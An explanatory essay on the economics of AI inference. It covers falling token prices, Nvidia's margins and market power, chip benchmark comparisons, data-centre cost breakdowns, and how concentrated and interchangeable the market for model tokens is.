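# Cheap AI inference, Nvidia's market power and the number of frontier AI developers

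## Tokens, chips and the companies between them

AI companies sell the output of their models by the token, a short piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Running an existing model to produce tokens on request is called inference, and it has been getting cheaper. American businesses paid an effective 68 cents per million tokens in early September 2026, down from a peak of $1.15 in March. Roytburg reported these figures in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) from the records of Ramp, a corporate spending platform, and compared the way tokens now sell to the trade in salt or wheat.

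If tokens are becoming that sort of product, the change should matter to Nvidia, the dominant designer of the chips that produce them. It should also matter to frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest current capability and hope to pay for the training by selling tokens. People disagree about whether cheap inference would free these developers from their dependence on Nvidia and whether it would leave more or fewer of them in business.

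### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that combines them with a text to predict the next token. Training sets the parameters. Chips run the unfinished model on a vast body of text, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) explains that the chips work in parallel within each step, but every chip must share its results with all the others before the next step begins. Tens of thousands of chips must therefore work together as one machine, which makes the network between them very important to training.

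Inference does not change the model's parameters. The chips process the user's request, then generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token they must read the parameters and a stored record of the conversation so far, so memory speed often limits them more than arithmetic speed.

The same accelerators (chips built for AI computation) can both train AI models and run them. By May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips previously used for training.

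The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a marginal one. A developer pays for training before the model earns anything, and that cost stays the same however many questions the model answers, while each answer adds a little to the cost of inference. Inference also now uses more computing than training. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), investor research from Activant Capital, puts it at roughly two thirds of all AI computing, up from one third in 2023.

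### One request, from the application to the memory chip

Suppose a programmer asks Cursor, a coding application, to find a bug, and the request, the accompanying code and the reply total 10,000 tokens. At Ramp's average price, they would cost about 0.7 cents.

Cursor can buy those tokens from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't release the parameters of their best models. It can also buy them from a company that hosts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run. *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, by the financial firm Galaxy, compares this part of the business to a trading venue. Hosts such as Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI quote prices and hold computing capacity as inventory, while the marketplace OpenRouter matches them with buyers for a 5.5% fee.

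Whoever runs the model needs a data centre full of accelerators and usually rents at least part of it. They may rent from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave and Nebius.

It is a bit puzzling that neoclouds exist at all, given the hyperscalers' long head start. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, offers an explanation in *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia. The hyperscalers had become very good at dividing one server safely among many tenants. That skill mattered little for AI customers, who take whole racks on long contracts, and some of the custom networking equipment behind it slowed AI work down. Patel also thinks the neoclouds built faster because their staff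 own shares and get rich if the computers arrive early.

The cloud company in turn buys its accelerators, most often from Nvidia. Nvidia designs chips and writes the software for them, but other companies manufacture them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the manufacturing process in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive at the time. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. TSMC makes the processors and the network switches, and packages the processors with high-speed memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Another manufacturer in Taiwan assembles the racks.

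Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, which is made in the same factory. It develops one version with the chip company Broadcom and another, with a different architecture, with MediaTek. Google runs its Gemini models on TPUs and supplies the chips to outside customers, including Anthropic. It is therefore a model developer, a chip designer and a cloud company, and its cloud also offers Nvidia's chips. Amazon has its own accelerator, Trainium.

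Further down the supply chain, there are few suppliers to choose from. Dozens of firms once made leading-edge chips, but the cost of a new factory doubled about every four years, and Evans now counts only one, TSMC. Three companies supply the memory. *Economic futures for LLM inference*, an essay on the blog Splitting Infinity, calls chip production a serial monopoly, a chain of sellers that face little competition and can each add a markup. The company that sells the tokens ends up paying all of those markups, which limits what it can ever earn, according to the essay.

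### Margins, market power and concentration

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods. A chip that costs $30 to make and sells for $100 has a gross margin of 70%, about the figure Huang accepted for Nvidia in the interview. Evans puts the margin on inference at 40 to 50%. His figure includes the cost of the servers, owned or rented, but not the cost of training the next model. So 50 to 60 cents of every dollar that customers spend on tokens goes on producing them, and training has to be paid for out of the rest.

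A lasting high margin is a sign of market power, a seller's ability to keep its price well above cost without losing its customers. A company can have a large market share without having market power. Suppose an accelerator costs any manufacturer $30 to make. One company sells 80 of every 100, and two rivals sell ten each at $32. Both rivals make equally good chips and could make as many as buyers ordered. If buyers can switch chips over a weekend, the big company cannot charge much more than $32 either, so its gross margin is only about 6% despite its 80% share.

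Now suppose every customer of the big company has written software for its chips, and moving to a rival would cost $68 per chip in engineers' time. The big company can charge almost $100 per chip before any of them would save money by switching. Market shares are unchanged, but the margin is now close to 70%.

Competition authorities condense market shares into a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index or HHI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) defines it as the sum of the squares of the percentage shares. It approaches zero in a market of many small sellers and reaches 10,000 with a single one. For the invented market the sum is:

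80² + 10² + 10² = 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600

American authorities generally consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. This market's index is 6,600, and it would be the same whether the leader made a profit of 6% or 70%. High concentration is a reason to suspect market power, but whether the leader has that power depends on how easily buyers can switch to other suppliers.

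### Interchangeable models and interchangeable chips

A commodity is a good that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it, so sellers compete on price. People who say AI is becoming a commodity may mean models or chips, and people debating the claim often switch between the two.

Models are interchangeable when buyers do not care which company's model they use. Open-weight models come closest to this because their parameters are identical whichever company hosts them. *Observations about LLM inference pricing* calls them a commodity for that reason, but its survey found that hosts charge substantially different prices for the same model. Evans sees a mid-single-digit number of frontier model companies whose products are generally equivalent because they are built from mostly the same science and data.

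A price per million tokens, though, averages over real differences between tokens. The FinOps Foundation, a body concerned with managing cloud spending, points out that a token from a small classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories, say) is a different good from one that a reasoning model produces while processing a long document. Customers also care how fast tokens arrive.

Chips are interchangeable when a developer does not care whose chip runs its model. In an argument with Huang about this, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips. Huang replied that moving a model to other chips takes a lot of work and that models built on Nvidia's chips run best on them.

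Dylan Patel's account suggests how both may be right. Developers increasingly practise co-design, shaping the model, its software and the chip to fit one another. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, chose the dimensions of its V3 model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs badly on TPUs, though TPUs are excellent for models of other shapes. A company can therefore do without Nvidia if it plans for TPUs from the start, but when it downloads another developer's model, it inherits that developer's choice of chip.

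Even a chip that fits has to save the buyer money. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a rival chip could be up to 70% worse than Nvidia's and still compete, because Nvidia's customers pay a 70% margin. Huang replied that the firms that help build custom chips take a margin of about 65%. At those margins, if both chips cost $30 to make, Nvidia's would sell for $100 and the custom one for about $86, a modest saving. The saving would grow if the customer did more of the design work itself, leaving less for a partner to mark up.

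The distinction matters because the two cases move profit in opposite directions. If only models are interchangeable, developers undercut one another while still paying Nvidia's price, so they bear most of the loss. If only chips are interchangeable, developers can bargain Nvidia down and keep the difference. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has a vision of AI that resembles the first case. ProMarket likens it to Microsoft's licensing of its operating system MS-DOS to every computer maker that wanted it. The machines became cheap and interchangeable, and the profit went to the software. If the same happened to models, the profit would go to the layers around them, including computing. A falling token price alone is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia is losing market power.

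### Three claims about cheap inference and its suppliers

One claim is that cheap inference would weaken Nvidia. Stratechery argues that AI agents will increasingly work with no person waiting for the answer, so slower chips and cheaper memory will be good enough, making Nvidia's premium harder to justify. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* adds that AI coding agents threaten the hold of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips.

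Another is that only a few firms can produce tokens at a competitive cost. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2025) find that economies of scale and scope may push the market for large models towards concentration, or even natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Their argument covers training as well as inference. Modern Descartes' *The AI Infra War*, a blog post by an employee of the data company Databricks, covered only inference and predicted that a few companies would run models at scale, on thin margins.

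The last is that supplier financing, meaning money, shares or guarantees that a seller gives a customer, affects who can build frontier models. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that no venture capital fund would have put $5 billion to $10 billion into a young AI developer, so Anthropic turned to Google and Amazon, which invested heavily and gained a user for their chips. He said his mistake was failing to see that such developers had nowhere else to get the money, though he doubted that Nvidia could have invested that much at the time even if he had seen it. Nvidia has since invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Dylan Patel thinks Nvidia has another reason to support neoclouds and new AI developers, which is that if a few hyperscalers and three model developers controlled the market, its customers would have, or could build, their own chips.

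## What it costs to produce a token

How much Nvidia stands to lose from cheap inference depends partly on how much of a token's cost is Nvidia's profit today. An accelerator costs its owner about the same each hour however many tokens it produces, so the cost of a token depends on hourly output:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation) × 1,000,000

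The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and utilisation is the share of time the hardware does useful work. Suppose an accelerator costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second when busy. If it is always busy, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, at 83 cents per million. If it is idle half the time, the cost doubles to $1.67 per million.

Three dollars an hour is a realistic cost for one chip. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts the full cost of owning and running one chip at $1.84 an hour in Nvidia's GB200 system, $2.36 in the later GB300 and $3.57 in the new Vera Rubin. Each system links 72 chips in one rack. GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after Hopper and before Rubin. A Rubin chip costs nearly twice as much per hour as a GB200 chip, so it has to produce nearly twice as many tokens per hour to match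 the GB200's cost per token.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the prompt. All of its tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of them in parallel, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, called decode, the chips generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Memory speed is usually the limit in this stage, because the chips do only a little arithmetic with each parameter they fetch from memory.

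SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculate the maximum speed of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model. With its parameters stored as four-bit numbers, each new token requires reading about 21 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can read 64,000 gigabytes a second, so a single user could receive at most about 3,000 tokens a second. Real systems are much slower: the fastest result in the SemiAnalysis data was 181 tokens a second until specialised software called TileRT reached 340. The shortfall comes from delays in starting and coordinating thousands of small programs on the chips. These delays matter more as each token takes less time.

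Serving one user this way is wasteful, because the chips read all those gigabytes to produce one token. With batching, they process many users' requests together and use each parameter they fetch for several users. But each user also adds some arithmetic and a separate record of the conversation for the chips to read, so each step takes longer for everyone in the batch.

Dylan Patel gave Sequoia a hypothetical example in which a piece of hardware serves 100 users at 10 tokens a second each, or 1,000 tokens a second in total. With only one user, it produces 250 tokens a second. If the hardware costs $3 an hour, a million tokens cost $0.83 with 100 users and $3.33 with one. The single user gets a 500-token answer in 2 seconds instead of 50, at four times the cost per token.

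The trade-off can be much steeper on real hardware. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each chip from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. At $3 an hour per chip, the cost would rise from 14 cents per million tokens to $4.17. The cost of a token therefore depends on the speed, even for one model on one chip. A firm that processes documents overnight can accept a low speed, while programmers pay extra for the "fast modes" that AI developers now sell.

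Operators can reduce the trade-off by running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, a method called disaggregation. Each group can then use the batch size and software that suit its stage.

### Where the money goes

Most of the hourly cost is the price of equipment. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, summarises a May 2026 model of a typical one-gigawatt data centre that an American hyperscaler owns and fills with GB200 systems. The data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI spreads the up-front cost over each asset's life and adds a return for investors, which brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year.

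| Part of the cost | Share | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the accelerators | 60% | 5.1 |
| Networking | about 8% | 0.7 |
| Building, cooling and power equipment | about 21% | 1.8 |
| Electricity | about 7% | 0.6 |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other costs | about 4% | 0.3 |

The share for servers comes directly from Epoch AI. The other rows are approximate and based on its published inputs. They are reasonably consistent with the investment firm Bernstein's figures in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, where mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of up-front spending. Those systems make up a smaller share of the yearly cost because buildings last longer than chips.

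Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of a token by only about 7%. The working life of the chips matters far more. The data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years, and about $7 billion if the equipment lasts seven.

Now suppose that all of the servers' 60% share goes to Nvidia and that Nvidia has a gross margin of 75%. Of every dollar spent on producing tokens, Nvidia receives 60 cents, of which 15 cents covers the cost of making the chips and 45 cents is gross profit. If its margin fell to 50%, the same chips would sell for 30 cents. The other 40 cents of costs would not change, so the same tokens would cost 70 cents, or 30% less.

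A rough check gives a similar share. Live in the Future's *Semiconductors* puts Nvidia's margin at 75% and its gross profit on a B200 at about $28,500. Epoch AI multiplies a server's price by 0.24 to get its yearly cost. At that rate, Nvidia's profit on one chip costs the chip's owner about $6,800 a year, or 78 cents an hour. That is 42% of the $1.84 hourly cost of a GB200, a closely related chip.

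Both calculations are approximate. The 45% figure is too high because servers contain parts from other companies, though Nvidia's sales of networking equipment partly or fully offset this. For a developer that rents its chips, the cloud company's markup reduces Nvidia's share. Customers would also see a smaller percentage saving than developers, because the price of a token includes the developer's margin. If that margin is 40 to 50%, as Evans estimates for inference, Nvidia's gross profit is roughly a quarter of what the customer pays.

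Cheaper Nvidia chips would not affect the profits of Nvidia's suppliers either, which are part of the 15 cents. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Bernstein estimates that the chip factory gets only 2.5 to 3% of the up-front cost of a GB200 data centre.

### Comparing chips with InferenceX

A cheap chip can produce expensive tokens if it is slow, so a fair comparison needs both the chip's hourly cost and the number of tokens it produces per hour. The most thorough public source is SemiAnalysis's benchmark, InferenceX. It began as InferenceMAX, and *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) introduced the current name in February.

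According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, each test is a public script that fixes the chip, model, software and number format. SemiAnalysis runs the script on real hardware under several levels of load and publishes the logs, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat the test. SemiAnalysis then plots each chip's output against the speed each user gets, and divides an estimated hourly cost by the output. The tests rerun whenever the configuration changes, for instance after a software update.

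The older tests send unrelated requests, typically with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In August 2026, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) added a test that imitates AI coding agents. The test is based on 393 recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It replaces the text but keeps the lengths and timing of the requests. Most of each prompt in such a session repeats earlier material, so a system that has kept its earlier results can skip much of the prefill. Memory capacity and the routing of requests therefore matter more than in the older tests.

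Google's TPUs joined the comparison in September. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, on Google's TPU7x and on Nvidia's B200 and B300, which are both Blackwell chips. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. The TPU was slower than the Nvidia chips at most settings, but its lower hourly cost made its tokens cheaper.

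That comparison favored the TPU in some ways. All the chips used eight-bit numbers, but Blackwell can also calculate with four-bit numbers, which the TPU7x cannot. Nvidia keeps its lead when Blackwell uses them. Nvidia's GB300 racks, with prefill and decode on separate chips, also delivered about 30% more tokens per dollar at medium response times. Google had not yet finished the equivalent software for outside customers. On this evidence, the TPU is a serious competitor on cost but is not clearly cheaper.

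Dylan Patel told Sequoia that SemiAnalysis was adding Amazon's Trainium to its benchmark, but in late November 2026 the benchmark still listed only chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI. The gap is significant because Patel also said that Anthropic does much of its inference on Trainium. OpenAI's entry is Jalapeño, a chip of its own design. SemiAnalysis tested it in the lab with OpenAI's engineers and found that it produced more tokens per watt than Blackwell in almost every scenario. That helps a company that cannot get more power, but it doesn't establish a lower cost per token, because electricity is a small part of the total.

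Software strongly affects how Nvidia compares with AMD, its main rival in selling general-purpose AI chips. On the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, AMD's MI355X matched the B200 on some measures until 21 August, when a software update for Nvidia's chips put the B200 ahead. On GLM 5.3, at 150 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's cost per token was as little as a fifth of AMD's. Quilici and colleagues calculated that Nvidia would still have been cheaper if AMD had given its chips away. This is plausible because, if chips are 60% of the cost, as in the breakdown above, free chips would make tokens only 2.5 times cheaper. But that test used the same open-source program on both companies' chips. With AMD's own software, AMD beat the GB300 over part of the range.

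Chip rankings also change with the workload. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares chips at 200 tokens a second per user. On Qwen3.5, the GB300 cost more than five times as much per token as the B200 in the older test, but about half as much in the agent test. This is partly because the GB300 used eight-bit numbers in the older test and four-bit numbers in the agent test, while the B200 did the opposite.

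InferenceX has other limits. It covers models that outsiders can download, so it gives no direct figure for Claude or GPT. Its costs are SemiAnalysis' estimates for a very large buyer, and they leave out the idle hours of a real service. As SemiAnalysis notes in *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, checking whether an agent completes its tasks correctly requires a separate kind of test. The cost per million tokens also depends on whether input tokens are counted. In a test with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, $0.18 per million total tokens is the same cost as $1.62 per million output tokens.

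### Hardware, software and model design

Cutting Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% would produce a one-time saving of 30%. Engineers have achieved much larger savings. Dylan Patel estimates that the cost of a given quality of output falls about 60-fold a year. NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* cites an MIT estimate of up to tenfold. Even the lower estimate is far more than chips alone could deliver.

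The same NVIDIA post gives figures for DeepInfra, a company that hosts open-weight models. Its cost for one large model fell from 20 cents per million tokens on Hopper to 10 cents on Blackwell, then to 5 cents when it switched to four-bit numbers. The new chip accounts for the first halving, while the second required both a chip that can calculate in the four-bit format and a model converted to it. Using fewer bits per number reduces the data fetched for each token but makes the numbers less precise. NVIDIA says the model stayed as accurate as customers expect, while the SemiAnalysis team that tested the TPU reports some loss of quality.

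Claims about new chips are often much larger. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that Rubin's cost per token is up to 35 times lower than the GB300's. Ibarra and colleagues found Rubin only about 1.5 times cheaper per token than the GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about three times cheaper at 200. They used early data from CoreWeave that SemiAnalysis had not verified. They warn that the ratio grows very large near an older system's top speed, where that system can serve very few users.

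Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much software improvements lower costs. At 200 tokens a second, Rubin was about five times cheaper than a GB200 running 2025 software, but only three times cheaper than one running July 2026 software. Better software therefore cut the cost of tokens on the same GB200 by about 40% in roughly a year, more than the hypothetical cut in Nvidia's margin would.

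Multi-token prediction is one such improvement, but it requires a model with extra components that guess several tokens ahead. The model checks the guesses in a single pass, so one read of the parameters can yield several tokens. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that this cut the cost on a GB300 from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. A few correct guesses per pass cannot alone account for a twentyfold saving. Most of it probably comes from larger batches, because when each user needs a fixed speed, faster decoding lets the operator put more users in a batch.

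Model design can reduce the computation needed for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters are divided into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion, or 3%, for any one token. All the parameters still have to be held in memory, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, does not fit on a single B200 server.

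Batching is harder with such models because different users' tokens need different experts. An operator may have to read most of the model while each expert handles only a few tokens. Operators usually deal with this by spreading the experts over more chips. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts in each layer that uses them, so a server with eight chips must keep 32 on each chip, while a group of 64 chips needs only four on each. Each chip then has fewer experts to read and more tokens to process with each one.

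It is hard to say how much each source contributed to the total. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that ordinary progress in chip manufacturing gives about 25% a year. He put the gain from Hopper to Blackwell at up to 50-fold and credited it largely to mixture-of-experts models and to software that spreads them across many chips. Dylan Patel puts the same gain at about 30-fold for DeepSeek's model in the most optimised setup. DeepInfra got a fourfold gain, which suggests that ordinary operators may gain much less.

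Dylan Patel thinks model design has contributed more than hardware or software over the past three years, as small models have overtaken the large ones of 2023. He also thinks the three are hard to separate. Doubling the efficiency of each would give an eightfold gain, but he argues that designing them together can give a hundredfold gain. The difference matters to Nvidia because a smaller model is cheaper to run on anyone's chips, while the gains from co-design may not carry over to a rival's.

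## How interchangeable inference has become

Tokens can become cheaper to produce without becoming a commodity. In a commodity market, no seller could charge much more than the others, so each seller's share of revenue would be close to its share of volume. Inference looks somewhat like this at the cheap end, where many companies host the same open-weight models. But the leading closed models cost several times as much per token and still bring in most of the revenue.

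### How fast prices have fallen

Researchers usually measure AI prices at a constant capability, by picking a test score and finding the cheapest model that reached it at each date. Epoch AI did this with six tests and found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so they may not last. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a GPT-4-class model on OpenRouter fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year.

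Some of that fall in price may reflect smaller profit margins rather than lower costs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) assembled a large dataset of the cost of running benchmarks and looked at open-weight models separately. It treats the open-weight trend as the better guide to technical improvement, because competition among hosts should keep the price of an open-weight model near the cost of running it. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, found that open-weight prices had fallen less than the lowest prices overall, and more evenly across levels of quality. This suggests that the steepest falls partly reflect cheap open-weight models entering the market alongside closed models that had been priced far above cost.

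In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) instead used list prices, collecting the March 2026 prices of 318 models on OpenRouter and 62 milestone prices going back to 2020. Du then sorted the milestone prices into three tiers and fitted an exponential decline to each.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time for the price to halve | Variation the trend explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
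| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Even economy-tier prices fall by only about 47% a year on Du's measure, far less than 40-fold. The main reason is that Du compares models of similar price, while Epoch AI compares models of similar ability. If a developer replaces a $3 model with a much better one at $3, Du's measure shows no change.

Defining the tiers by price also biases the trends. A model whose price drops from $6 to $4 leaves the flagship tier, and the models that remain are expensive by definition. Du also applies the limits inconsistently. Du gives GPT-4 as an example of a flagship model, but uses its $30 price to illustrate the decline of the middle tier. The fitted curve for the middle tier starts at about $61 in June 2020 and is still slightly above $5 at the end of 2025, so it is above the tier's upper limit for the whole period.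 The half-lives are therefore not very reliable. The flagship result is more useful as a negative finding, since the 12 prices from 2024 to early 2026 show no steady decline.

Du also reports that prices began falling faster in May 2024. That month, DeepSeek began selling its V2 model at 14 cents per million input tokens, and OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, down from $30 for GPT-4. Du tested many dates and chose the one with the strongest result, which makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. But the LessWrong analysis also found an irregular trend around that month, and suggested that cheap open-weight models had pushed down the prices of the closed models that followed.

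Du estimates that the inference market's concentration, measured by HHI, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, using the 2,500 threshold for high concentration that American authorities abandoned in 2023. Under the current threshold of 1,800, it is still highly concentrated. Competition probably increased, but its exact level is uncertain because Du had no sales volumes and estimated market shares indirectly.

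Some prices rose in 2026. In *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) found that Google's models had roughly tripled in price each year, that OpenAI's flagship price had fallen and then risen, and that budget models had also become more expensive. These comparisons are between successive models, so customers also got a better model for the higher price. Changes in how models divide text into tokens offset part of the increase. Demirer and colleagues found that closed developers rarely change a model's price after release, so a price rise usually comes with a new model.

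A customer's bill also depends on how many tokens each task takes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that recent training methods improve models mainly by enabling them to make good use of longer outputs, which makes each answer more expensive. Epoch AI accepts that this happens but replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability still falls quickly. A customer can therefore pay more each year because its work has become harder, even while the cost of any given level of ability falls.

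### One model, many hosts

Open-weight models are the best test of whether tokens can be a commodity. The number of companies selling inference through OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, and 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts each. Most closed models had only one seller. Cloud companies that resold closed models almost always charged the same price as the developer, probably because their contracts require it.

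The hosts compete on price. Weighted by usage, about 10.5% of open-weight prices changed in a given week, compared with 0.9% of closed-model prices. Open-weight models also cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, a figure Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat in the 2026 version of the paper.

Speed explains part of the large price differences that remain between hosts of the same model. In about 14% of cases, a host produced tokens more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model, and faster hosts tended to charge more. The service can also differ because hosts can shorten the longest prompt they accept or store the parameters less precisely.

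Customers also respond surprisingly little to price. Demirer and colleagues estimated how a host's daily sales of a model change with the host's price and found an elasticity of 1.11, meaning a 10% price cut raises the number of tokens sold by about 11%. In a textbook commodity market, the same cut would attract nearly every customer. The blogger whoisnnamdi points out in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that with an elasticity so close to one, a seller that cuts its price earns about the same revenue as before.

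This estimate probably understates competition. A seller that maximises profit at a constant elasticity would set its price as follows:

price ÷ marginal cost = elasticity ÷ (elasticity − 1) = 1.11 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 10

Dozens of hosts of freely available models probably cannot charge ten times their marginal cost. The study relied on day-to-day price changes, but a business may take months to move its software to a cheaper host. Some of the measured response came from OpenRouter's automatic routing, which chooses hosts partly by price, rather than from customers' decisions.

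### Tokens and dollars

Closed frontier models account for a larger share of spending than of tokens. The best recent evidence comes from Vercel, a cloud company whose AI Gateway passes customers' requests to many models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 65% of the spending for 30% of the tokens in July 2026. Models from four open-weight developers accounted for 36% of the tokens and about 9% of the spending. Anthropic's average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other developers combined.

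When prices differ this much, average prices can be misleading. Suppose customers buy 100 million tokens from an expensive model at $5 per million and 100 million from a cheap one at 10 cents per million. The average price is $2.55 per million. The next month they buy 110 million expensive tokens and 300 million cheap ones. The average price falls to $1.41, even though neither model's price has changed and the expensive model's revenue has grown by 10%. The cheap model now supplies 73% of the tokens but earns 5% of the revenue.

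Something similar happened on Vercel's gateway, where the average price per token rose almost 20% in May, stayed flat in June and fell 13.6% in July. July's average would hardly have changed if customers had kept June's mix of models. OpenAI's average price fell to 58% of its June level because 85% of its additional tokens came from GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model. Peterson (2026) notes in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that OpenAI's token volume on the gateway nearly doubled in July, while the value of those tokens at list prices rose only about 15%.

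Ramp's records show that the average price American businesses paid fell 41% between March and September. This fall may have a similar explanation. The average covers everything those businesses bought, so the fall does not by itself show that any developer cut its prices.

Vercel's figures have limits too, because they value every token at the list price, which hides discounts, and cover customers who chose a service designed for using many models. But Peterson reports that Anthropic's total annualised revenue also grew quickly, from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May. A shortage of computing capacity helped, since even a commodity can sell far above cost when it is scarce. A shortage alone would not explain, though, why customers paid Anthropic over four times as much as its rivals on the same gateway.

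Open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled in July, after staying below 4% from April to June while their share of tokens nearly tripled. Almost all of the increase went to two new models for long tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. The combined share of the four largest frontier developers fell to 89%, after at least seven months at 93% or more.

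Open-weight models' share of tokens has since risen much further. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that it reached a record 62% on the gateway on 22 August. Their share on OpenRouter had been about 25% in December 2025. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, later put the open-weight share at 69%. Neither figure measures how spending was divided.

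### How readily buyers switch

On Vercel's gateway, a customer can change models by editing one line of code. Among teams with substantial usage in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their tokens to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. Models added to the gateway in the previous six months produced 81% of July's tokens. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* had found in the spring that customers using open-weight models showed no loyalty to particular developers.

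Claude Fable 5, an expensive Anthropic model, returned to the gateway on 1 July after export controls had taken it off the market for three weeks. Its daily volume went back to almost exactly the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it had not used it before. Many of the earlier users had presumably switched to something else, and the model was good enough to attract new ones.

Other businesses switch less. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud up to June 2025, which show that more than half of the firms used only one model in a typical month. Most of the others gave over 90% of their usage to one model, which looks more like experimenting with alternatives than dividing work among them. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026), based on data from the software-monitoring company's customers, found that teams increasingly keep several models in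 use. Yet the most common model in its March 2026 data was still GPT-4o, which was nearly two years old. Businesses with a working application have little reason to test a replacement model, even a cheaper one.

Customers can also change models without changing suppliers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the new model's usage on OpenRouter grew almost exactly as fast as usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost hardly any usage. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed in February, but this turnover is weak evidence of competition between companies if each company's new model mainly replaces its old one.

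Customers do move cheap work between companies. Google's share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. Anthropic's share of spending stayed above 60% in every month Vercel measured. Anthropic has no very cheap model, so customers who want to save a lot of money have to switch companies, whereas OpenAI's and Google's customers can move to a cheaper model from the same company.

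Customers with the same kind of work tend to choose the same developers. Demirer and colleagues found HHIs between 3,000 and 5,000 for many separate uses of AI on OpenRouter, including programming, health and marketing. The HHI for translation was close to 8,000. The figure for all uses together was much lower, because different developers lead in different kinds of work. A low HHI for the whole market can therefore make models seem more interchangeable than they are for a particular kind of work.

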